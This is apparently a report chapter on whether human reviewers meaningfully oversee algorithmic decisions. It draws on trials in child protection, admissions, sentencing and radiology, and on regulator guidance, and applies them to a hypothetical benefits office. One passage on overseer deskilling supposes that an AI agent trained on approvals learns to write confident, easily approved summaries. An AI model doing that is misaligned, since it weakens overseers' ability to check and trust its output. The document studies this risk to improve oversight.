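Some of the best evidence for combining people and models comes from a randomised trial at a child protection agency in a Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Each child had been reported as possibly abused or neglected, and a team of about five social workers had to decide whether to send an investigator. For randomly chosen families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The team was free to ignore the score.

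Children had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries if their teams had access to the score, although the agency did not investigate more families. The injury result alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), but an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment showed a significant fall of 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not the way they combined them, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

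The teams investigated high-scoring children about as often with the score as without it, so they did not get this result by obeying the model. The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and had no access to the new allegation. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The model could also give a high score to a child with a long history when the caller described nothing that legally counted as abuse. The workers' training included examples of this kind, so they knew what the model could not take into account.

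Teams mentioned custody, siblings and recent family changes more often in their notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Consistent with this explanation, almost all the benefits were in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

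The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, so the researchers simulated one in which the 30% of children with the highest scores were investigated. They favoured the model by assuming that children whom the workers had investigated, but the model would have skipped, would have been no worse off without an investigation. For realistic effects of an investigation, the real teams still did slightly better than the simulated model, but the difference was within statistical error. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the score helped the workers than that the workers made better decisions than the model would have made alone. The simulated model would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

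*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues found workers at a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score misstated the risk. They overrode it even though this sometimes required a supervisor's approval.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues found an ethical way to vary the score that a reviewer sees. They trained two models for a selective American university on slightly different years of admissions data. The models gave different scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models were about equally accurate, so no applicant received a score from a model known to be worse.

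Where the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. Chance could easily explain the gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large effect of the score, but not one that would matter to applicants. A gain of one point would raise an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

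Resisting a score also doesn't show that an officer can correct it, because an officer who never looked at the score would produce the same result as one who weighed it and spotted its faults. The experiment could not measure accuracy because there is no agreed right answer about who deserves a place. The university used the score only as a rough guide, with no threshold for rejection, and officers had recommendation letters that the models lacked. A benefits reviewer who sees "probably refuse" beside a claim may feel more pressure to agree than these officers did.

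### Judges and risk scores

American judges have used risk scores for years when deciding whether to release defendants before trial or how long to sentence them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on these decisions. They found little sign of automation bias. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentences fell over time.

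The first randomised field trial of such a tool covered 1,891 cases and found no significant difference in errors about reoffending between decisions made with and without the score. The decisions followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. But Grimon and Mills point out that the trial evaluated only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

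Judges often override the scores, with very different results. The review describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm. The judges had information that the algorithm lacked. Those who outperformed it were less likely to release defendants when the case file described aggravating circumstances or a violent charge. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

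Overrides can also introduce bias. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants. Lee and colleagues describe a study of bail in Kentucky, which found that judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. In child protection, however, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for Black and white children, and the workers narrowed it to 9%.

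An override that ignores the predicted risk is not always a mistake. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes the offence less blameworthy. Researchers who evaluate such a decision only by later arrests will count a difference in values as an error.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

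The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

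One group decided without AI. A second received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The third received advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair model's advice removed that tendency but not bias by nationality, and the discriminatory model's advice led them to favour men instead. Participants' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices about equally in all three groups.

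Yet the advice had little influence on any single choice. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals had "largely ignored" the advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warned that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. Both descriptions fit the data, because a model that shifts thousands of decisions slightly in the same direction changes the totals even though each reviewer feels independent.

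The experiment was a hard test for reviewers. Participants saw only six facts about each applicant, and the discriminatory model used all six, so they could add little except their own preferences. They also had a financial reason to follow that model, because it predicted performance better than the fair one in the researchers' data. A recruiter who could interview the applicants might do better, although the British regulator's findings on recruitment suggest that many applicants never get that much attention.

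### Wrong advice in medicine

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, measured how much incorrect advice can mislead specialists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The researchers showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

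| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the benefits office's reviewers did only as well as the very experienced radiologists, they would wrongly refuse about 55 of the 100 eligible claimants in the high band each month. The earlier calculation of where to place checkpoints assumed they would wrongly refuse five. The tasks differ too much for 55 to be a forecast, but the gap shows how much the calculation depends on an assumption that few offices have tested.

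The experiment used a fictional AI product whose suggestions were wrong far more often than a useful product's should be. In the later Swedish mammography trial, which took place in real screening, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. Although wrong advice can badly mislead radiologists, they can still do better overall with AI if wrong advice is rare and right advice helps enough.

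Other medical experiments have also found that AI advice can help or harm accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. Incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. The paper also cites research that found non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with wrong advice.

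Doctors can also gain little from a model that is usually right. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Current models are much stronger, but that does not help if doctors disregard their correct answers.

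### People and models, together and apart

Two large reviews have combined such experiments. One of them, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

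The result depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
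| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers hypothesise that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Somebody who knows birds may recognise a wrong answer, but people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have to guess which advice to reject.

Most of those experiments came before the wide use of generative AI. A newer review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on far fewer results, because only 171 of the 1,955 included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers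 checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

These averages are evidence against the assumption that adding a person makes an accurate model safer, but they don't show that an office should remove its reviewers. The experiments cover only tasks that a person and an AI can each do alone, and they score only what the researchers chose to measure. A benefits reviewer can phone an employer to get new information about a claim, while someone judging a fixed set of pictures has no way to learn more.

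### Why reviewers miss errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) divides automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. A reviewer at the benefits office makes an error of omission if they don't notice that payroll data is missing because the software gave no warning. They make an error of commission if they refuse a claim because of its high score, even though the payslips in the file prove eligibility. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

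*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, can distort the judgement even of a reviewer who reads everything. After seeing a score of 85%, a reviewer may be suspicious of a gap in the payslips that would otherwise have seemed harmless. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list anchoring among the biases that experiments have found in jurors and professional judges. In Colorado, the team heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score, which may have limited the effect, but the trial did not test a different order.

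Reviewers also find it hard to stay vigilant when errors are rare. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms. In the benefits office's high band, where 5% of scores are wrong, a reviewer would have to handle about 240 claims to see 12. Most of the time, checking the file only confirms the score, so the reviewer comes to see checking as a waste of time. A more accurate model makes this worse, because reviewers see errors even less often.

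Laboratory studies often miss this effect because they need enough errors or cases of disease to count. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to study how high prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. By contrast, screening in the Swedish trial's AI group found roughly six cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the scans may search more carefully than one on an ordinary shift.

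Time pressure has more effect when an answer is hard to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to AI as independent checking became harder. A reviewer can compare a date of birth with a passport in seconds, but confirming irregular earnings may mean calling three employers. When the queue is long, the reviewer is likely to skip those calls, even though the model is wrong most often on claims with irregular earnings.

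Fear of blame can make a benefits reviewer defer to the score, but it may lead a judge to override it. The public notices when a released defendant commits a crime but can't see when a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. This might explain why some judges override advice to release, though studies of overrides rarely establish the motive. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

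Long use of a model may also erode the skill needed to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

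This is direct evidence of worse performance without AI, but it comes from an observational study of 1,443 examinations. Differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within months, even though they already knew how to work without AI. In a benefits office, the problem could develop more slowly, with new reviewers never learning to assess a claim without first seeing a score.

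### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they are flawed, partly because most evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask. For example, London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were.

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that promising human review makes a faulty system acceptable without repairing it. Errors, bias and inflexibility are reasons not to use an algorithm, but policymakers answer these objections by saying that a person will check its output. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics raised its limitations.

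Green finds the same contradiction in a 2016 decision by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence, and that if the score can change it, the court's assurance does not protect the defendant.

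Human oversight also changes who gets blamed when an automated system fails. The nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the people who chose it. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a poor investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The detective should have investigated properly, but the department's leaders had chosen a system that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96% of the time. At the benefits office, the reviewer's name would be on each wrongful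 refusal, although the director set the thresholds and decided how many claims a reviewer handles.

Green proposes to move the burden of proof from the reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits. For the rest, the proper role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

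| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wanted people and the algorithm to work together, it would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then running experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish its justification and could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

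### Replies to Green

Green's first claim is weaker now than it was in 2022. In the Colorado trial, outcomes were better when social workers had a score and full discretion, and research on judges finds less deference than he feared. He had already acknowledged one exception, the finding that child welfare workers overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The broad claim that people cannot oversee algorithms does not fit these cases, although the mammography experiment and the Joint Research Centre's study support it in others.

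Defenders of human review can also argue that if the law or public opinion rules out full automation, the realistic alternative to a person with a model is a person without one. On average, people in the experiments did better with AI than without it. This result supports giving reviewers the model, but it doesn't justify presenting reviewers as a safeguard against the model.

Reviewers also do things that accuracy scores don't measure. They can ask a claimant why the payroll record is blank, explain a refusal, or notice that a rule produces an absurd result. A claimant may value being heard even if the decision stays the same. But this applies only if the reviewer talks to the claimant, and much of the review that Green criticises involves no contact with claimants.

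The claim that oversight legitimises bad systems is harder to test. Green shows that agencies and courts use human review to answer criticism, but he does not measure how many would have dropped their algorithms without human review to cite. Some might have automated the decision completely, with worse results. His remedy could also become a formality if agencies write standard justifications that few members of the public read.

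One part of his argument would hold even if reviewers were excellent. If they caught every false match in a facial recognition system, people who object to mass surveillance would have just as much reason to object, and the system would be easier to defend. Better review can fix wrong outputs, but it is up to the people who approve the system to decide whether a government should use an algorithm for that kind of decision at all.

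### Conditions for good review

Reviewers do best when they have relevant information that the model lacks and know that the model lacks it. Colorado's social workers had the new allegation, and their training had covered the model's blind spots. The participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had no extra facts. The information has to be relevant. Some of the judges relied on an out-of-state address and did worse than the algorithm.

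The bird and hotel experiments suggest that reviewers' skill at the task also matters. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still failed to do so more than half the time. Even experienced reviewers therefore need an independent source of evidence.

The way an organisation uses the model may be just as important. In Colorado and at the university, staff could ignore the score, which was one input among several, and no threshold decided the case. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both answered the same question. These comparisons are between settings that differ in many ways, and no experiment has varied each condition separately.

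For the benefits office, the evidence suggests that its reviewers will catch some kinds of mistake much more often than others:

| Mistake in the high band | What the reviewer can check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll feed lost an employer's records | Payslips in the file | Usually caught, if the reviewer opens them |
| The model misreads irregular earnings from several jobs | Calls to each employer | Caught when there is time, missed when the queue is long |
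| An AI summary leaves out a letter that proves eligibility | The original file | Missed by anyone who reads only the summary |
| The model overstates the risk for a group that the reviewer also distrusts | The same documents as for other claimants | Often missed, because the score confirms the reviewer's own bias |

The AI summary is the easiest of these risks to overlook, because it may have been introduced to help reviewers work faster. Reviewers who used to read the file had information the model did not have. If they read only the summary, they lose that advantage and are in much the same position as the participants who saw only six facts.

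## Which designs keep a review meaningful?

A clearer screen would help a reviewer who misses a wrong score because the payslips are on page 40 of the file, but not one who finds the payslips and still refuses the claim because the manager criticises every override.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* offers a way to tell such failures apart. It came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in fields such as computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Its framework separates a task layer, in which the model and its users handle cases, from an oversight layer, in which people monitor that work, assess the risks, decide what to do and intervene. Monitoring has three preconditions and intervention has two:

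| Precondition | Failure at the benefits office | Measures that address it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The payslips are not in the file | Access to the full file, calls to employers |
| The reviewer notices it | The payslips are on page 40 and the reviewer has eight minutes | Limits on caseload, a clearer screen |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | A high score makes an ordinary gap in earnings look suspicious | Judging before seeing the score, training |
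| The reviewer is able to act | The manager criticises every override | Protection for people who override |
| A workable intervention exists | The software has stopped the payment before anyone looks | Review before the decision takes effect |

The framework also distinguishes three goals, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the model fails. Error detection means finding wrong output. Synergy means fixing wrong output while leaving correct output alone. The benefits office needs synergy, because a reviewer who paid every high-band claim would fix all 100 of the model's errors there but also make 1,900 wrongful payments.

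The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what revealed that two people had the same oversight role, so each might leave the work to the other. But nobody measured whether using the template led people to catch more errors.

### What two regulators recommend

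The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give reviewers a way to intervene. Reviewers need the information to evaluate its output and the freedom to override it. They also need "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to protect the people affected.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published a draft tool, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025. It consists mostly of questions, such as whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version of July 2025 covers the same four subjects, according to the authority's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

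The two regulators agree on most points. Both want reviewers to have enough time, relevant information, training that covers automation bias, and the freedom to override the model without fear. Both also suggest having reviewers sometimes judge a case before they see the model's output. They differ more on teamwork. The EDPS recommends that a second person check important decisions, while the Dutch draft describes a team that shares the work, for instance by pairing caseworkers with colleagues who understand the algorithm.

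The two documents' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they draw on some of the same material. Both cite Green, use the Polish employment service as an example, and refer to the same expert meeting in September 2024.

The legal force of the Dutch tool is also uncertain. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation asked whether it would be binding or advisory. However, the regulator has cited the tool in telling the Dutch tax authority, Belastingdienst, how to select people for checks. Belastingdienst's reply lists the regulator's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

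### Judging before seeing the score

The software can hide the score until the reviewer has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. It then shows the score, and the reviewer keeps or changes the decision. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, because the reviewer has no number to start from.

Provisional decisions also produce a useful record. EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation 95% of the time. Provisional decisions would show how often the officers would have reached the same rating by themselves, which the 95% figure does not show.

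The evidence for this measure is partly experimental. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research on *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about a case before they can see or accept an automated answer. It also notes early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. EDPS cites work on AI-assisted radiology to support thinking about the case first. In the Colorado and Swedish trials, staff looked at some of the evidence before some of the model's output, but neither trial tested the effect of this order separately.

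Writing down a provisional decision takes time, and a hurried reviewer may enter "refuse" just to reveal the score. Some reviewers may also stick to their first answer even when the model is right to disagree. Even with the score hidden, reviewers at the benefits office know that every claim they receive scored high, so they still have a reason to expect a refusal.

The Dutch draft suggests mixing in randomly chosen cases that the algorithm did not select. If the office added the 400 automatically paid claims it already audits each month, about 1,920 of the 2,400 claims in the queue would be ineligible. A reviewer could then expect 80% of claims to be ineligible, instead of 95%, and would have more reason to read each one.

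### The file as well as the score

The Dutch draft gives examples of what a person with the whole file can notice and an algorithm can miss. An enormous amount may look like fraud until someone notices a misplaced comma. An address field may be blank because the person's address is protected. An algorithm may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment.

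The best evidence for giving reviewers access to the file comes from comparing Colorado's social workers, who had information that the model lacked, with the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who had no such information. This comparison is only suggestive, because no experiment has varied access to the file while holding everything else constant.

More information can also do harm. A call to an employer may reveal that someone has claimed benefits, and the Dutch draft warns that a request for more information can burden the person concerned. A full file may contain details that trigger a reviewer's prejudices. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that the screen mask sensitive data the reviewer does not need. The benefits office might, for example, show the payslips but hide the claimant's nationality when it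 does not affect eligibility.

### Reasons for agreeing

Many systems prompt reviewers for an explanation only when they depart from the model's output, which makes agreement easier. If the model recommends refusing an eligible claimant, and an override takes a three-minute note while agreement takes one click, a reviewer who is behind schedule can save time by refusing the claim.

The remedy is to ask reviewers for the same short note whether they accept or reject the algorithm's output. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should be able to justify either decision. The 2025 EDPS report mentions an explanation only for rejected outputs, though its later checklist includes making every decision traceable to its grounds. Neither regulator cites an experiment on the measure, so it is based on expert opinion.

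The main weakness of a required note is that reviewers learn to write empty ones, such as "Score consistent with file," which would fit any claim. A form that requires a fact from the file, such as the date of the latest payslip, is harder to fill in without opening the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a question for high-stakes cases: "what evidence would change your mind?" A reviewer who answered it 200 times a month would soon have a stock reply, so the office should save it for unusual claims.

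### Time and caseload

A caseload limit protects the time reviewers have for each claim when referrals rise. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and breaks after demanding decisions. The Dutch draft says no single amount of time suits every decision, and recommends observing how long reviewers need.

Performance targets can undo such limits. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the incomes benefit claimants had declared, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The case illustrates the danger but doesn't show how much a limit would have helped.

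EDPS also cites aviation research that links time pressure to greater automation bias. This supports giving reviewers enough time, but not any particular limit. A minimum time per claim has even less support. A timer can disable the "refuse" button for five minutes, but it can't ensure that the reviewer spends that time examining the claim.

When reviewers reach the limit, the remaining claims have to wait. More careful reviews will therefore mean longer delays for claimants unless the office has other trained people to call on.

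### Permission to disagree

The power to override is of little use if people get into trouble for using it. The Dutch draft gives an example from Poland, where advisers at the employment service rarely corrected the profiles its algorithm produced. The algorithm's handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it".

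To avoid this, an organisation can write the power to override into the job description and stop counting overrides against reviewers. EDPS also recommends letting reviewers pause the whole system, without risk of reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. At the benefits office, a reviewer who sees five blank payroll records from one employer could then halt refusals that depend on those records until the duty manager has looked at them.

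The evidence consists of case studies like the Polish one. They show that fear can keep reviewers from overriding the system, but not that removing this fear makes decisions more accurate. Some overrides will be wrong even when reviewers make them freely, as with the judges who relied on an out-of-state address. The Dutch draft acknowledges that organisations still need to check the quality of decisions, and that such checks can discourage people from questioning the algorithm. One answer is to check decisions that follow the algorithm as closely as those that override it.

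### A second reviewer

Under the "four-eyes principle", a second person checks the decision. EDPS describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the parallel version, neither reviewer knows what the other decided, which prevents them from anchoring on each other's decisions.

Suppose each reviewer at the benefits office is wrong about 5% of claims, and a third person settles any disagreement. The gain depends on whether their mistakes are independent:

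| Arrangement | Hours a month | Eligible claims refused | Ineligible claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 400 | 5 | 95 |
| Two reviewers with independent mistakes | 838 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Two reviewers who make the same mistakes | 800 | 5 | 95 |

Two reviewers who see the same misleading score and the same incomplete file will probably be closer to the last row than they expect. A second reviewer therefore helps most when scores are hidden and files are better. Each reviewer may also rely on the other to do the work, as the hiring case showed.

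EDPS presents the principle as good practice but cites no experiment that measures its effect on AI-assisted decisions. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists who mostly read alone with AI found more cancers than pairs without it, which is a reason not to assume that two people are always better.

### Training, practice and rotation

Training on known failures shows reviewers what mistakes look like. At the benefits office, a trainer could show reviewers claims from the payroll fault and ask them to find the sign the claims had in common. According to EDPS, research has shown that exposing people to failures during training can reduce automation bias. Colorado's social workers had this kind of training, though the trial did not isolate its effect.

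Reviewers may become good at spotting familiar faults but miss new ones. A new model version can also make the examples obsolete, so the EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

Practice without the tool is meant to preserve the skill of deciding a claim from scratch. Rotation moves people between tasks so that checking does not become a habit. For rotation, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a 1996 study of how reallocating tasks affects people's monitoring of automated systems, but evidence from benefits work would be more relevant. A drawback of rotation is that someone who moves every month has less chance to learn details such as how seasonal farm workers are paid.

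### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score is meant to direct attention to doubtful cases, which it can do only if it is accurate. In the benefits office's high band, the average raw score is 85%, but 95% of the claims are ineligible. The office could instead display "95 in 100 similar past claims were ineligible". This would be more accurate, but it might lead more reviewers to stop reading.

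In the month of the payroll fault, either number would be badly misleading for the affected claims. A warning that the payroll record is missing would help more, because the reviewer would know what to check.

Experiments with explanations have had mixed results. EDPS describes a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the model's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose the right treatment less often. EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias, and earlier research by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations sometimes increased overreliance.

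These findings may be compatible. An explanation such as "High risk because of irregular earnings" sounds reasonable but gives the reviewer nothing to test, whereas a reviewer can check "No payroll record from this employer in May" against a payslip. The second kind of explanation makes an error easier to find, though this is an interpretation of the studies, which did not test it directly.

The Dutch draft warns that showing a risk score in red may imply that someone has committed fraud. A plain black number avoids that suggestion without taking reviewers any more time.

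### What overseers asked for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people to do oversight work and then design a better screen for it. They held four workshops with three participants each. Two groups were computer scientists and two were psychologists, and all 12 participants had grading experience.

Each participant had 20 minutes to check the marks a language model had given to 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, then concluded that this was inefficient and frustrating. Later they proposed concentrating on some answers, such as those with zero or full marks or those near the pass mark. In a further session, the groups built paper models of the screen they wanted.

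Faas and colleagues identified four needs: a clear role, an understanding of the AI, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other people or the AI. They combined these with a psychological model of good work to produce 12 design considerations. One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students, while another, who looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, had a better experience. The benefits office could likewise tell reviewers that their job is to find the eligible people in the high band, as well as to confirm refusals.

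Some of the proposals would be risky at the benefits office. Two groups removed the button that accepts each individual grade, so that overseers would not feel obliged to check them all. This makes sense when overseers only need to check a sample, but if the benefits office removed such a button, it could send out refusals that nobody had considered. British and EU law would probably treat those as solely automated decisions. Two other groups tried to make the AI seem like a colleague, one with a chatbot that had a humanlike name and the other with an animated penguin. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a humanlike AI may increase bias.

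The workshops are good evidence of how oversight feels to people who are new to it. They did not measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more mistakes, and none of the participants had months of experience with this kind of work.

### Does overseeing erode the skill it needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that months of such work can make people worse at it. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

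The overseer of an AI agent receives more plans, actions and text than anyone can read closely, so they start to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing. They look for less evidence and gradually lose the habit, which new staff may never develop. If developers then train the agent on the overseer's approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens the next review.

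The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. The Polish colonoscopy study is consistent with a loss of skill. The paper also relies on accounts from individual software developers and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that a trained overseer catches fewer errors after six months. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more often than new ones, which fits poorly with a steady slide into passivity, although they may still miss more.

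The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a longer plan unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. To find out whether overseers do adapt, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and test them at intervals.

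The paper groups its remedies into six kinds:

- **Friction:** the overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- **Decision design:** the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** the organisation watches for signs that reviews are getting shallower.
- **Training:** staff regularly do the task without AI.
- **Scheduling:** breaks, rotation and shifts limit fatigue.
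- **Role design:** the overseer has the right expertise and gains nothing from approving the output.

This position paper tests none of its proposals. Most come from earlier research, some of it experimental, on tasks such as searching with AI or monitoring automated equipment. Two monitoring proposals are new and untested. One tracks whether an overseer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the overseer tires.

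### Redesigning the benefits office's checkpoint

At present the office spends 400 hours a month on 2,000 referrals. The reviewer opens a claim, sees the score and an AI summary, and has 12 minutes to decide. In the new version, the claim goes through these steps:

1. The reviewer opens the original file, without the score or the summary, and records a provisional decision with one fact that supports it.
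2. If the file doesn't settle the question, the reviewer calls the claimant or, with the claimant's agreement, the employer.
3. The software reveals the score, the summary and any warnings about missing data.
4. The reviewer makes the final decision and gives a short reason, whether or not it matches the score.
5. If the claimant has no other income, a second reviewer judges the claim separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

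The office should choose claims for the fifth step before anyone decides them. If only proposed refusals went to a second reviewer, that person would know that the first had proposed a refusal.

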